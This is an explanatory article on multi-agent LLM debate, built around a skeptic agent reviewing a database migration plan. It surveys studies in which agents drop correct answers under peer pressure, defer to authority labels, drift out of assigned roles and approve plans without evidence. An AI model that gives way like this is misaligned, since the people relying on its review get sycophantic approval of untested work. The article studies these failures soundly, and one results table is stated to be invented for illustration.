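The group results are less favourable to debate. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.22% of the time at the start. This rose to 77.35% both after the agents reconsidered alone and after they read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, the full exchange produced 107 newly correct group answers and 107 newly wrong ones. It also used 57% more tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, which determine much of the cost.

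The same control therefore weakens the evidence for both sycophancy and the benefits of debate, because some of the concessions and improvements would have happened without a peer.

### Arguments that only look like arguments

When an agent changes its answer after reading an argument, the new answer is not necessarily better. In the 487 cases where an agent kept its answer until it read the reasoning, it was slightly more likely to switch from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

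Hao and colleagues had a single peer present the same wrong answer in four ways to find out what in a message was moving the agents. They used 500 cases, chosen from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead. They also ran these cases on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus, models from two other developers. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the wrong answer.

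| What the peer supplied | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| A claim that the answer was correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| General text with no real argument | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| A specific but wrong argument | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

The general text included remarks such as that the option fits the context and that nothing clearly rules it out. Compared with a plain claim, it made GPT-4o 13.4 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer and DeepSeek 12.0 points less likely. The effect on GPT-4o was much smaller in a different version of the test. Specific wrong arguments were the most effective with all three models, but they were also longer than the other messages.

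These rates are much higher than ordinary debate would produce. The researchers chose vulnerable cases and always told the agent that it had previously given the correct answer, though in almost half the cases GPT-4o had actually given a different one. The differences in rates between messages are more informative than the rates themselves.

The design agent's untested claim that going back would take under ten minutes is also a specific argument. If the skeptic agent changes its verdict in response, the claim's content may well be the reason, but the new verdict may still be wrong.

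### Some models waver far more than others

GPT-4o's rate of second thoughts is a poor guide to other models' rates. When reconsidering alone on MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its answer in 11.91% of cases and Qwen3-Plus in 74.07%. Each figure covers only the questions on which that model's own copies disagreed, so the two sets of questions also differ.

For DeepSeek, strict conformity was more common than second thoughts (136 cases against 84). Qwen3-Plus changed its answer in 47.83% of cases when it saw its peers' answers, less often than when it reconsidered alone. Hao and colleagues suggest that the peers may have restrained an otherwise unstable model. A builder who measured only how often Qwen3-Plus changed its answer in a debate would miss that it did so even more often alone.

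The wording of the request also affects how often a model changes its answers. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The word "reconsider" may suggest that something is wrong with the answer, in which case even the condition without peers includes some pressure from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Separating the peers' words from a longer prompt

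Reading other agents' messages also lengthens a model's context, which could disturb its reasoning regardless of what the messages contain. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with their teams of ten small models over three rounds. In the debate condition, each agent received its own previous answer and the other nine agents' reasoning. In the self-correction condition, it received the same kind of revision prompt without peer messages. Another condition replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems.

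They used GSM-Hard, a set of school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult subjects such as college physics. The table gives the percentage accuracy of the team's vote after three rounds.

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
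| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Ministral's result on GSM-Hard shows why the extra condition is useful. Debate left accuracy 27.6 points below self-correction, but unrelated reasoning alone lowered it by 17.0 points. Most of the drop may therefore come from having other text in the prompt rather than from bad advice from peers. The control is imperfect because reasoning about another problem can still contain useful arithmetic, which may be why Qwen's best GSM-Hard result came in this condition.

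Self-correction beat debate in all six rows, while debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. Llama's differences were not statistically significant, and Ministral's on MMLU-Hard was only about ten answers in 300. The safest conclusion is that these small models gained nothing from reading each other's work that they couldn't get by revising their own.

Bertalanič and Fortuna divide the failures into three types. In sycophantic conformity, an agent uncritically adopts the majority's answer. In contextual fragility, an agent abandons a correct answer because the added text disrupts its reasoning. In consensus collapse, the problem described earlier, the vote misses a correct answer that some agent holds.

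The evidence for sycophantic conformity is weaker than the headline figure of 85.5% makes it look. That figure appears to count every agent whose answer matches the most common peer answer, whether or not the agent changed its answer. On this measure, a version of Qwen3-8B that reasons at length scored 97.4% in the final round on MMLU-Hard, although it changed only 2.2% of its answers. Even agents that had read only about unrelated problems scored around 25%, the rate expected by chance with four options.

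How often agents abandon right answers is more revealing. In the final round on GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B agents gave up 6.9% of their right answers in debate and 6.2% in self-correction, so peers can account for little of the loss in debate. Ministral gave up 70.0% of its right answers in debate on the same test but only 14.8% on MMLU-Hard, which suggests how readily a model abandons right answers depends a lot on the task.

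Some apparent changes of mind are replies that were cut off before they stated an answer. With replies on MMLU-Hard limited to 350 tokens, 82.2% of Ministral's replies in the last round of debate were unreadable, mostly for this reason. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the gap between debate and self-correction shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3.

Consensus collapse also occurs without any debate. On MMLU-Hard, at least one agent in a Llama team had the right answer but the team's vote missed it in 24.3% of cases after debate and 41.7% after self-correction. The rate of these misses therefore can't show that agents gave in to each other.

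The case against debate may be weaker for models that reason at length. The reasoning version of Qwen3-8B reached 90.0% on MMLU-Hard with debate and 87.0% with self-correction, though the test had only 100 questions. On GSM-Hard it did slightly worse with debate.

### Testing the skeptic agent's withdrawal

The clinic could run the same kind of test on its skeptic agent by saving the exchange just before the agent withdrew its objection. The saved context contains the plan and the objection that nobody has ever restored the backup. The builder then varies what comes next and asks for a verdict twenty times per version. The results below are invented to show how to read such a test.

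| What follows the objection | Withdrawals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Only a request for a verdict | 3 |
| A statement that the design agent still considers the plan sound | 5 |
| A reply of normal length about an unrelated phone system | 4 |
| The real reply, with its untested figure of ten minutes | 15 |
| A report of a completed restore, with the measured time | 19 |

The three withdrawals without a reply are second thoughts. Even if all three would also have occurred among the 15 withdrawals after the real reply, the other 12 still need another explanation. If *w* is the share of runs that end in withdrawal, the part that depends on the reply is therefore at least

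$$\frac{w_{\text{reply}} - w_{\text{alone}}}{w_{\text{reply}}} = \frac{0.75 - 0.15}{0.75} = 80\%$$

With only twenty runs per version, the estimates are rough, and the difference between three and five withdrawals could easily be chance. The unrelated reply had little effect, so the length of the context probably didn't cause the withdrawals. A bare statement of the design agent's opinion also had little effect, which is evidence against pressure as the cause. In this imaginary case, the content of the reply persuaded the skeptic agent.

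The skeptic agent shouldn't have withdrawn its objection after an untested figure, but it did so almost as often as after a real restore. It barely distinguishes an assertion from the test it asked for. A builder who diagnosed sycophancy and told it to be less agreeable might miss this problem. Requiring it to ask for evidence would be a better remedy. If the skeptic agent had withdrawn 14 times after a bare opinion, instead of five, pressure would be the more likely explanation, unless it had good reason to trust the design agent's judgement.

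Every version should end with the same neutral request for a verdict. Before running the test, the builder needs a rule for what counts as a withdrawal, such as the skeptic agent no longer requiring a successful restore before the move. If the design agent has revised the plan, every version should include the new plan, even the one without a reply, because the skeptic agent may rightly drop its objection after reading the plan itself.

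Later rounds are harder to test. By round three, the skeptic agent's context contains earlier replies from the design agent, and removing the latest one doesn't remove their influence. Hao and colleagues studied only one round of exposure to peers, so their design doesn't readily solve this problem. They could also look up the right answer to every question, whereas for the clinic's plan, someone has to find out whether the backup restores.

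## Why one agent gives way to the more confident one

The skeptic agent moves further toward the design agent's position when it gives that agent's view more weight relative to its own. It also moves further when the design agent hardly changes its position than when both agents compromise. Researchers have long modelled this process in groups of people, and their models show how an objection can fade even though neither agent has learned anything new.

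### Two models of influence

Suppose each agent in the clinic's pair assigns a probability to the migration plan being sound. The design agent starts at 0.9 and the skeptic agent at 0.3. The design agent gives its partner's probability a weight of 0.2, and the skeptic agent gives its partner's a weight of 0.8.

In DeGroot's model, each agent takes a weighted average of the beliefs in the group every round. If *w* is the skeptic agent's weight on its partner, and *x*(*k*) is a belief after round *k*, then

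$$x_{\text{skeptic}}(k+1) = (1-w)\,x_{\text{skeptic}}(k) + w\,x_{\text{design}}(k)$$

Friedkin and Johnsen's model lets each agent hold on to part of its first belief. In a simple version, all the weight that an agent doesn't give its partner goes to that first belief:

$$x_{\text{skeptic}}(k+1) = (1-w)\,x_{\text{skeptic}}(0) + w\,x_{\text{design}}(k)$$

The design agent follows the same rules with its own weight of 0.2.

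| Round | DeGroot: design agent | DeGroot: skeptic agent | Friedkin–Johnsen: design agent | Friedkin–Johnsen: skeptic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Eventually | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

Under DeGroot's rule the agents agree after one round, but only because the two weights add up to one. Under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule they never quite agree. The design agent regains most of its confidence in round two, partly because the skeptic agent's belief has risen to 0.78. But that 0.78 comes mostly from the design agent's own opening belief of 0.9.

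Nobody has restored a backup during the deliberation, and neither formula has a term for whether the plan is sound. If the clinic's program counted any belief above 0.7 as approval, the skeptic agent would approve in round one under both models.

The skeptic agent gives way partly because it defers and partly because the design agent holds its position. If the design agent also gave its partner's view a weight of 0.8, the design agent would settle at 0.63 and the skeptic agent at 0.57 under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule. The skeptic agent would then end up 19 points less convinced than before, even though it was just as deferential. *Belief in Authority* (2026) found a similar pattern among agents that evaluate answers together. When the researchers gave one agent an authoritative role name, the others ended up agreeing with it. The paper attributes this to the authority agent keeping its position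 and the others being too ready to agree, rather than to active deference to authority.

The weights in the example are assumptions. A skeptic agent instructed to find faults would probably give its partner less weight, and a design agent instructed to revise would probably give its partner more.

### Beliefs that rise above where anyone started

An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so in both models no agent's belief can leave the range in which the group began. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) checked whether language models' beliefs also stay within that range.

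Pokharel and Dantu had three agents, all copies of one model, read a list of symptoms, rank the five most likely diseases and give a probability for each. Over five more rounds, each agent saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then ranked the diseases again. They ran ten cases three times with each of three open models. With Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of the correct disease rose more than 0.10 above every agent's starting value in 77% of runs, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. In one Llama run, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93 even though the agents started with nearly identical beliefs.

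Their explanation is that each agent has a hidden anchor, a belief that pulls on it in every round whatever its neighbour writes:

$$x_i(k+1) = x_i(k) - \alpha\,[x_i(k) - x_j(k)] - \beta_i\,[x_i(k) - b_i]$$

Here α is the strength of the pull toward neighbour *j*, and β the strength of the pull toward the anchor *b*. If the anchor is the agent's first belief, this becomes Friedkin and Johnsen's model. If both agents in the clinic's pair had anchors at 0.95, they would both drift to 0.95, wherever they started. This is a worry for two agents that run on the same model. The skeptic agent's opening 0.3 might come mainly from its instructions to find faults, and over the rounds the agent might drift back to the model's default belief about routine migrations.

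The evidence for anchors is thin. Pokharel and Dantu fitted each version of their model to two runs of a case and used it to predict the third. For Llama, the anchor version explained 44% of the variation in the step-by-step changes, compared with about 5% for the older versions. For Qwen, it did no better than the older versions, and for gpt-oss it did much worse than guessing the average change. Pokharel and Dantu acknowledge that their positive result rests on one language model, and that they inferred the anchors from the agents' answers rather than finding them inside the language model.

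A simpler explanation for the rise is that agents may treat a neighbour's agreement as fresh evidence. If two doctors start from even odds and each reach 60% from separate evidence, combining their evidence should take them to 69%. Copies of one model working from the same symptoms have little separate evidence to combine, but an agent that treats agreement as fresh evidence would still become more confident in the same way. Every agent also saw a neighbour's answer in every later round, so the experiment can't show how far an agent's confidence would have risen if it had reconsidered alone.

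### The first word and the last

The design agent writes a whole plan before the skeptic agent writes anything. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) measured the effect of speaking first. In each debate, two copies of a weaker model and one copy of a stronger model spoke in a fixed order for four rounds. Every model except the first speaker had read another model's answer before giving its own.

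When the strong and weak models disagreed before the debate and the debate settled on one of their two answers, the strong model's answer won 79.8% of the time if that model spoke first and 58.8% if it spoke last. Speaking order had a much smaller effect on accuracy over all questions, which was 68.8% when the strong model spoke first and 66.4% when it spoke last.

The advantage of speaking first doesn't seem to depend on having the better case. In the simulated debates of *Beyond Inefficiency* (2026), the agent that opened won significantly more than half the time, whichever side it argued. The paper suggests anchoring as an explanation, the human tendency to adjust too little from the first piece of information. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried every speaking order for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent. It reports that the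 opening speaker shifted attitudes in the first rounds on abortion, climate change and gun violence, but that the difference had mostly gone by the concluding remarks. A loop that stops at the first approval may well stop before the effect fades.

The researchers could choose which agent went first in these experiments, but the clinic can't swap the order because a skeptic agent has to read a plan before it can criticise it.

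The design agent's defence is also the last thing the skeptic agent reads before its next verdict. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that reordered the finished answers an agent reads before updating. The later answers had more influence. This effect can coexist with a first-speaker advantage, because an opening message affects what everyone writes afterwards, while reading order affects how a model uses messages that already exist. A design agent that opens the exchange and then answers each objection could benefit from both.

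### The same argument as a follow-up message

In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) compared two ways of presenting a model with an argument against its answer. They collected exam questions that two models had answered differently. In the follow-up condition, the first model received the second model's answer and reasoning as a user's reply. In the other condition, it saw both answers side by side and chose which was more accurate. They also tried shorter and more casual replies.

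The table gives average percentages across eight models. The last column covers only cases where the model had been right, so accepting the challenge was a mistake.

| How the challenge reached the model | Accepted | Accepted although the model had been right |
|---|---|---|
| Side by side with its own answer | 43.6 | 31.1 |
| Follow-up with full reasoning | 56.1 | 45.2 |
| Follow-up with about half the reasoning | 43.3 | 34.3 |
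| Follow-up with only the answer, in a neutral format | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is …" | 53.8 | 42.5 |
| "The answer should be …" | 84.5 | 75.7 |

Seven of the eight models, all but GPT-4o-mini, accepted the full argument more often as a follow-up than in a side-by-side comparison. The gap was very large for some models, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which gave up a right answer in 80.3% of cases after a follow-up and 43.4% in a side-by-side comparison. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 23.5% and 13.4%.

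This is close to the skeptic agent's situation, because the arguments came from another language model but arrived in the user role. It makes it more plausible that the format encourages the skeptic agent to give way, but doesn't settle the question, since a follow-up differs from a side-by-side comparison in timing and wording as well as apparent source.

More reasoning made the challenge more persuasive, which favours an agent that has just written a detailed plan and can quote from it. The quality of the reasoning also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Flash, another language model, graded both sides' reasoning in 319 cases, and the models had tended to accept the challenges with better reasoning. Xu and colleagues also prompted agents to be more or less talkative, and the wordier agents didn't reliably gain influence.

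The bare assertion at the bottom of the table is harder to explain because it contains no reasoning, yet models accepted it three and a half times as often as the neutral message with the same answer. A model may treat "the answer should be C" as a correction from someone who has the answer key. Confident wording had a much weaker effect in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, and the effect differed between models, so the most persuasive phrasing probably depends on the model.

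Giving way was more often an improvement in Kim and Khashabi's sample than it would be in a design review, because they chose a challenger that was right whenever the model had been wrong. A design agent that defends an untested backup belongs in the table's last column.

### More chances to reconsider

In each additional round, the skeptic agent receives a request to reconsider its verdict. Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such requests on their own. Six models from 2025 or earlier judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated. They then received either a neutral "Are you sure?" with a request to reconsider, or a message from a user who claimed to believe the opposite of the model's answer. In another condition, they listed reasons for and against their verdict before giving a final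 one.

The neutral question changed between 4% and 11% of verdicts, depending on the model, and the contradiction changed between 15.5% and 34%. Average accuracy was 60.4% at first, 58.6% after the neutral question, 56.9% after the list of reasons and 54.2% after the contradiction. Models that reason at length before answering were not clearly more resistant.

Jittham concludes that extra turns amplify sycophancy, but the paper's main measure, the rise in the share of reviews that a model calls genuine, doesn't capture it well. The user contradicted verdicts in both directions, so a model that gave in every time could just as easily have called fewer reviews genuine.

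The paper's numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives an average rise of 12.8 percentage points, but its six individual results average 11.2. On average, 19.4% of verdicts went from right to wrong under contradiction and about 6% went from wrong to right. That should have lowered accuracy by around 13 points, but the paper reports a loss of 6.3 points. At first, GPT-4.1 labeled only 15 of the 200 reviews as fabricated, too few to produce both the rise and the number of changed verdicts that the paper lists for it.

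The study's broad finding, that a contradiction changes more verdicts than a neutral question, agrees with better-controlled work on how models reconsider their answers, but its estimate of the effect's size is unreliable. The study also stopped after one or two follow-ups, so it can't show that the pressure builds up over five rounds of a design discussion.

### Is the more confident agent more often right?

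Giving way to a confident partner is sensible when confidence is a good sign of correctness, but the skeptic agent can only go by stated confidence, such as the design agent's remark that a migration of this size is routine. In Kim and Khashabi's experiment, the most assertive wording was a poor guide. Models accepted challenges worded this way 17.1 percentage points more often when their original answer was wrong than when it was right. When they compared the two answers side by side, they accepted the challenge only about half as often, but the gap was 24.6 points, so their decisions depended more on which answer was right.

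Confidence can also refer to the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens as it writes. Its partner never sees these, but developers can often record the probability of each token the model picked. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) examined these probabilities in a pair of agents much like the clinic's. A Constructor argues for a position as fully as it can, and an Auditor then looks for errors, gaps and unsupported claims in that argument.

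GPT-4o-mini played both the Constructor, which argued for a student essay's strengths, and the Auditor, which argued for its weaknesses. GPT-5-mini rated each argument on how well it followed instructions, justified its claims and used evidence. It also flagged severe failures. Through the middle of the responses, the Constructor's token probabilities were about 0.05 higher than the Auditor's.

Confidence was also more closely related to quality in the Constructor's work than in the Auditor's. Its average correlation with rated quality was 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor, where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation. Given one argument with a severe failure and one without, the best confidence measure would identify the one with the failure 80.4% of the time for the Constructor and 63.4% for the Auditor, compared with 50% for guessing.

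A companion paper, *Early-Token Confidence Predicts Reasoning Quality in Multi-Agent LLM Debate* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), examines where in a response the model's confidence best predicts quality. Here the roles are called Advocate and Skeptic. The spread in confidence over the first three tokens was the best predictor of the Skeptic's overall quality in both sets of essays, with correlations of 0.208 and 0.196. It was also the best predictor for the Advocate in one set, but in the other, median confidence over the whole response did better. Confidence varies most at the start of a response and then levels off, which may be why the opening tokens are useful predictors.

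The averages in *The Confident Liar* match the companion paper's results for its two essay sets, so the papers apparently describe the same experiment and don't independently confirm each other. Both papers also report the best of many confidence measures for each comparison, which makes the correlations look stronger than they would be on new essays.

The gap between the roles may come from the kinds of mistakes each one made. According to the companion paper, the Advocate mostly failed by exaggerating, which it could do to any degree. The Skeptic mostly failed by commenting on the placeholders that hid names and numbers in the essays, though its instructions said to ignore them. That error is either present or absent, so it leaves little variation for confidence to predict. A skeptic agent reviewing a database migration would make other kinds of mistakes, so the same gap may not appear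 there.

Neither paper compares confidence with the essays' correct scores or tests whether the Auditor backs down. Their results still give a reason not to settle disputes by siding with the agent whose tokens have higher probabilities. The Constructor's tokens were more predictable overall, so this rule would tend to favour the design agent regardless of the objection.

### Deferring to a label

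An agent gives weight to its partner's view partly because it knows the view is its partner's. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured this effect by removing the labels that told an agent which answer was its own and which was a peer's. The debates were among five copies of a model, and each copy saw one peer. The study recorded how often an agent adopted the peer's answer (conformity) and how often it kept its own (obstinacy) when the two answers differed.

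Both answers came from the same model, so on average neither deserved more trust. An unbiased agent should adopt its peer's answer about as often as it keeps its own. On medical exam questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept its own 19.2% of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%.

Choi and colleagues separate the agent's own beliefs from the influence of the label:

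$$\text{conformity} - \text{obstinacy} = \frac{(\alpha_{\text{peer}} - \alpha_{\text{own}}) + (w_{\text{peer}} - w_{\text{own}})}{A}$$

The first bracket compares the agent's prior belief in each answer. The second compares the weights it gives the labels "peer" and "self", and *A* is a total that scales the result. Removing the labels should make the second bracket zero, so the change in the gap measures the labels' effect. The labels favored the peer's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. Both exceptions were with Mistral-7B, and on school mathematics the labels made it favor its own answers.

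Much of the deference was harmful, because when the labels were removed, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of abandoning a right answer for a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3% on the medical questions, while its rate of correcting a wrong answer fell by only 14.9%. Unlike most experiments on giving way, this one leaves the argument itself unchanged, so it comes closer to isolating deference to the partner. The agents in this experiment were equals, though, and a skeptic agent could usually tell its own objection from a plan even without labels.

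Labels that suggest status can also sway an agent. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) finds that authority labels made models more likely to choose the endorsed answer, whether it was right or wrong, and warns against trusting labels such as "expert" or "team lead" without evidence. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) cites recent experiments in which a peer or user who seemed to be an expert could override an agent's correct reasoning. If the clinic's builder introduces the design agent as a senior database engineer, the skeptic agent may give more weight to the design agent's ten-minute estimate, although the title adds no evidence for it.

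Similarity may also matter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) cites work in which agents adopted wrong answers more often when the source shared their identity, so two agents with the same persona might be poorly suited to a review. However, *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) tested the labels "friend", "human expert" and "other LLM" and reports that models gave more weight to human experts than to other models. The skeptic agent could therefore defer a little less to a message tagged as another agent's, with a tag like the one Davidson and colleagues used, than to a message that seems to come from a person.

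## When the skeptic stops holding the skeptic's position

A skeptic agent opposes the plan because its system prompt tells it to, and that instruction can fail even if its partner applies no pressure. Role fidelity is how far an agent keeps arguing the side its instructions assign. In the clinic's exchange, the skeptic agent might approve the migration plan in its first message and never take up the role. It might object for three rounds and then start helping the design agent write the weekend checklist. Or it might stop objecting once someone has restored the backup and timed it, because the facts no longer support the objection. Counting objections would classify all three as the same failure, although the clinic should want the last one.

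### Some models never take up the role

In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had groups of agents draft a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. One model played every character in a session. The characters included an idealist, a libertarian and, in half of the 40 sessions, an authoritarian adversary called the Hegemon. Each character wrote proposals alone, reacted to the pooled proposals, made a final argument and then voted on every provision of the draft.

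The Hegemon cast 25.4% of its votes against, but the rate varied widely by model. It was 94% for GLM-4.5-Air and zero for both Mistral Small 3.2 and Elephant Alpha, a model from an undisclosed developer. Those last two models had failed to play the role before any debate began. The characters wrote their opening proposals without seeing one another's, and the Hegemon's already looked just like the cooperative ones. Ricaud and Galushko call its later agreement sycophantic, but they conclude that social pressure didn't cause the failure.

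These models may have been unwilling to play an authoritarian, but the Libertarian also voted no only 3% of the time with Mistral and never with Elephant, compared with 37.2% with Gemini. This suggests that the two models rarely voted no in any role. The rates are rough because some models had only two sessions with a Hegemon. Even an authoritarian could also sincerely support some provisions.

A direct order to disagree seems easier to follow. In a supplementary test, Qian told one committee member to oppose each incoming message. All of its replies were labeled as disagreement, including 26.7% as strong disagreement. In the ordinary debates, 52.3% of the corresponding replies were labeled as strong agreement. The clinic's builder can therefore probably get a skeptic agent to write objections, but they may not change the plan.

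Assigning roles may also do little for a team's results. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that worked on the same questions and differed in only one feature. Explicit roles had no detectable effect on how often the teams failed. Letting the agents retrieve evidence, however, reduced the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two tests that require combining facts from several documents.

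### A role can fade as the conversation grows

Persona drift is the gradual loss of an assigned character. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which an older Llama model drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. It also cites work in which instructions to debate made agents' personas less stable, which suggests that a skeptic agent may have trouble staying in its role.

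*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes a possible cause. As messages accumulate, the system prompt makes up less of the context, and the model may attend less to it. A 200-word prompt is 20% of a 1,000-word context and 2% of a 10,000-word one. If this explanation is right, a design agent that writes very long replies could weaken the skeptic agent's role, whatever the replies contain. The paper adds that sycophancy may compound the problem.

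Drift also depends on the subject. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared models' internal activity across different kinds of conversation. The models stayed close to their default assistant character when coding and writing, and moved furthest from it when discussing therapy and philosophy. This is only partly reassuring for design work, because a skeptic agent can lose its role by reverting to the default helpful assistant, which would look like stability on this measure.

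In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) studied agents that drop their own role and take on their partner's. They ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer agent and a seller agent negotiating over a hotel room, a car or supplies. Each agent had its own goals and private information. In one hotel negotiation, the customer agent began writing as if it worked for the hotel and proposed a package. The hotel's agent accepted the package without correcting the customer agent.

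Between 5% and 70% of conversations contained this kind of mirroring, depending on the model and the subject. The average was 32.8% for models that reason at length before answering and 37.7% for the others, and more reasoning effort made almost no difference. Mirroring typically appeared after seven or more turns, so a short deliberation might end before mirroring starts. A stronger system prompt, which told the customer agent that it represented only the customer's interests, made mirroring less common but didn't eliminate it.

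Customer agents lost their role more often than seller agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that training data may emphasize the business's side of such conversations. If models tend to fall back on the role of a helpful provider, the skeptic agent is probably more likely to lose its role than the design agent. The skeptic might, for example, begin suggesting what time the staff should start on Friday without writing that its objection was wrong.

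GPT-4o checked the conversations for mirroring and agreed with human reviewers in 91.1% of a sample of 150. The researchers checked only conversations that ended in a deal, which were 93.2% of the total, so they can't say whether mirroring makes a deal less likely. They do show that two agents can reach a deal after one has stopped representing its side. Similarly, a migration plan could be approved after the skeptic has stopped holding its position.

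### When the facts contradict the role

*When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) reports failures that neither a growing conversation nor a persuasive partner explains. Dietrich's system evaluates political statements, such as the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants in the long run. Three advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable, each receive the statement and a fact-check report. The critical advocate is supposed to look for weaknesses in the statement, and the charitable one is supposed to give it the benefit of the doubt.

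Another model, Mistral Large, reads each advocate's reasoning and classifies its stance as critical (−1), balanced (0) or charitable (+1). Role fidelity is the share of texts whose stance matches the assigned role. Two further measures show how far the texts depart from the role and in which direction. If *r* is the assigned stance and *r̂* the one that the classifier finds, then over *N* texts

$$\text{drift distance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\hat r_i - r_i| \qquad \text{drift direction} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat r_i - r_i)$$

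The critical advocate wrote 150 texts, of which 120 were critical, 24 balanced and 6 charitable. Its role fidelity was therefore 80%, and its drift distance was (24 × 1 + 6 × 2)/150 = 0.24. The charitable advocate wrote only 15 charitable texts, 66 balanced ones and 69 critical ones, so its fidelity was 10% and its drift distance was 1.36.

The charitable advocate had more trouble staying in its role than the critical one, the opposite of what we would expect if models were simply too agreeable to criticize. However, the two roles ran on different models, Gemini 2.5 Flash for the critic and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the charitable advocate. The prompt also gave the fact-check precedence over the role, so a charitable advocate that turned against a refuted statement was partly following instructions. When Dietrich told Claude to look for a valid core even in refuted statements, its role fidelity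 rose to 39% on English statements. Mistral Large reached 67% in the same role, but it was classifying its own texts in that test.

Dietrich also tested each role separately and sorted the texts by a score for the statement's factual quality. The table gives the number of texts at each score and the percentage that stayed in role.

| Factual score | Charitable advocate (Claude) | Critical advocate (Gemini) |
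|---|---|---|
| −2 | – | 22 texts, 100% |
| −1 (selectively distorted) | 75 texts, 0% | 72 texts, 78% |
| 0 (opinion or unverifiable) | 35 texts, 51% | 2 texts, 0% |
| +1 (largely plausible) | 40 texts, 100% | 32 texts, 0% |
| +2 (factually verified) | – | 22 texts, 0% |

Neither role held up when the facts were against it. The charitable advocate's rate was 0% at a score of −1, where the fact-check contradicts the statement, and Gemini stayed critical in none of the 56 texts with a score of 0 or higher, where the statement holds up. Dietrich compares the advocate's 0% with the critic's 78% at a score of −1 and concludes that the critical role survives contrary evidence better. But the fact-check supports the critic at that score, so the comparison doesn't show how the critic responds to contrary evidence.

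Dietrich's critic stayed in role in 78 of the 94 texts with a negative score, or 83%. This is better evidence that skeptics don't always give in, because the critic usually held its position when the facts supported it. The facts also support the clinic's skeptic agent as long as nobody has restored the backup. However, Dietrich's critic didn't have to answer a partner, so the result can't show whether it would have kept its position through five rounds of confident replies.

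Another weakness of the table is that the advocates assigned the factual scores themselves. An advocate that finds a statement plausible will tend to give it a good score and write favourably about it, so the score and the stance may reflect a single judgement. The breakdown also varies by model. Mistral Large stayed charitable in 31% of its English texts with a score of −1, while Claude never did.

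The classifier labeled the critic as having become charitable, rather than merely balanced, in all 54 texts that scored +1 or +2. Gemini apparently argued for the statements it was supposed to attack. A skeptic agent that finds no fault in a plan should report that, but if it starts defending the plan, it is doing the design agent's job and the clinic has no agent looking for further faults.

### A skeptic that never gives in

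In the film *12 Angry Men*, a jury begins with eleven votes for guilty and one for not guilty, and the lone dissenter gradually persuades the others. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) gave twelve agents the film's case file and characters. Six runs with GPT-4o and six with Llama-4-Scout started from the film's opening vote. In three more runs with each model, the jurors formed their own opening positions.

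In every run, the agent playing the dissenter kept raising reasonable doubts, but it almost never persuaded the rest of the jury. Of the 18 runs, 17 ended without a unanimous verdict. In the other, a Llama jury that had formed its own opening positions voted to acquit. No jury voted unanimously to convict, even when the dissenter started alone against eleven others.

Ersoz's GPT-4o juries changed about one vote per run, whereas in the experiment by Hao and colleagues, copies of GPT-4o that were alone in holding the right answer nearly always abandoned it after reading their peers' reasoning. Part of the difference probably comes from the prompts. The dissenting juror's prompt described him as "unshakeable in his commitment to justice" and listed his arguments, while the copies in Hao's experiment had only an answer they had just worked out. If the clinic's builder wants a skeptic agent that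 holds its position, giving it a detailed role may work better than relying on it to stand by its first critique.

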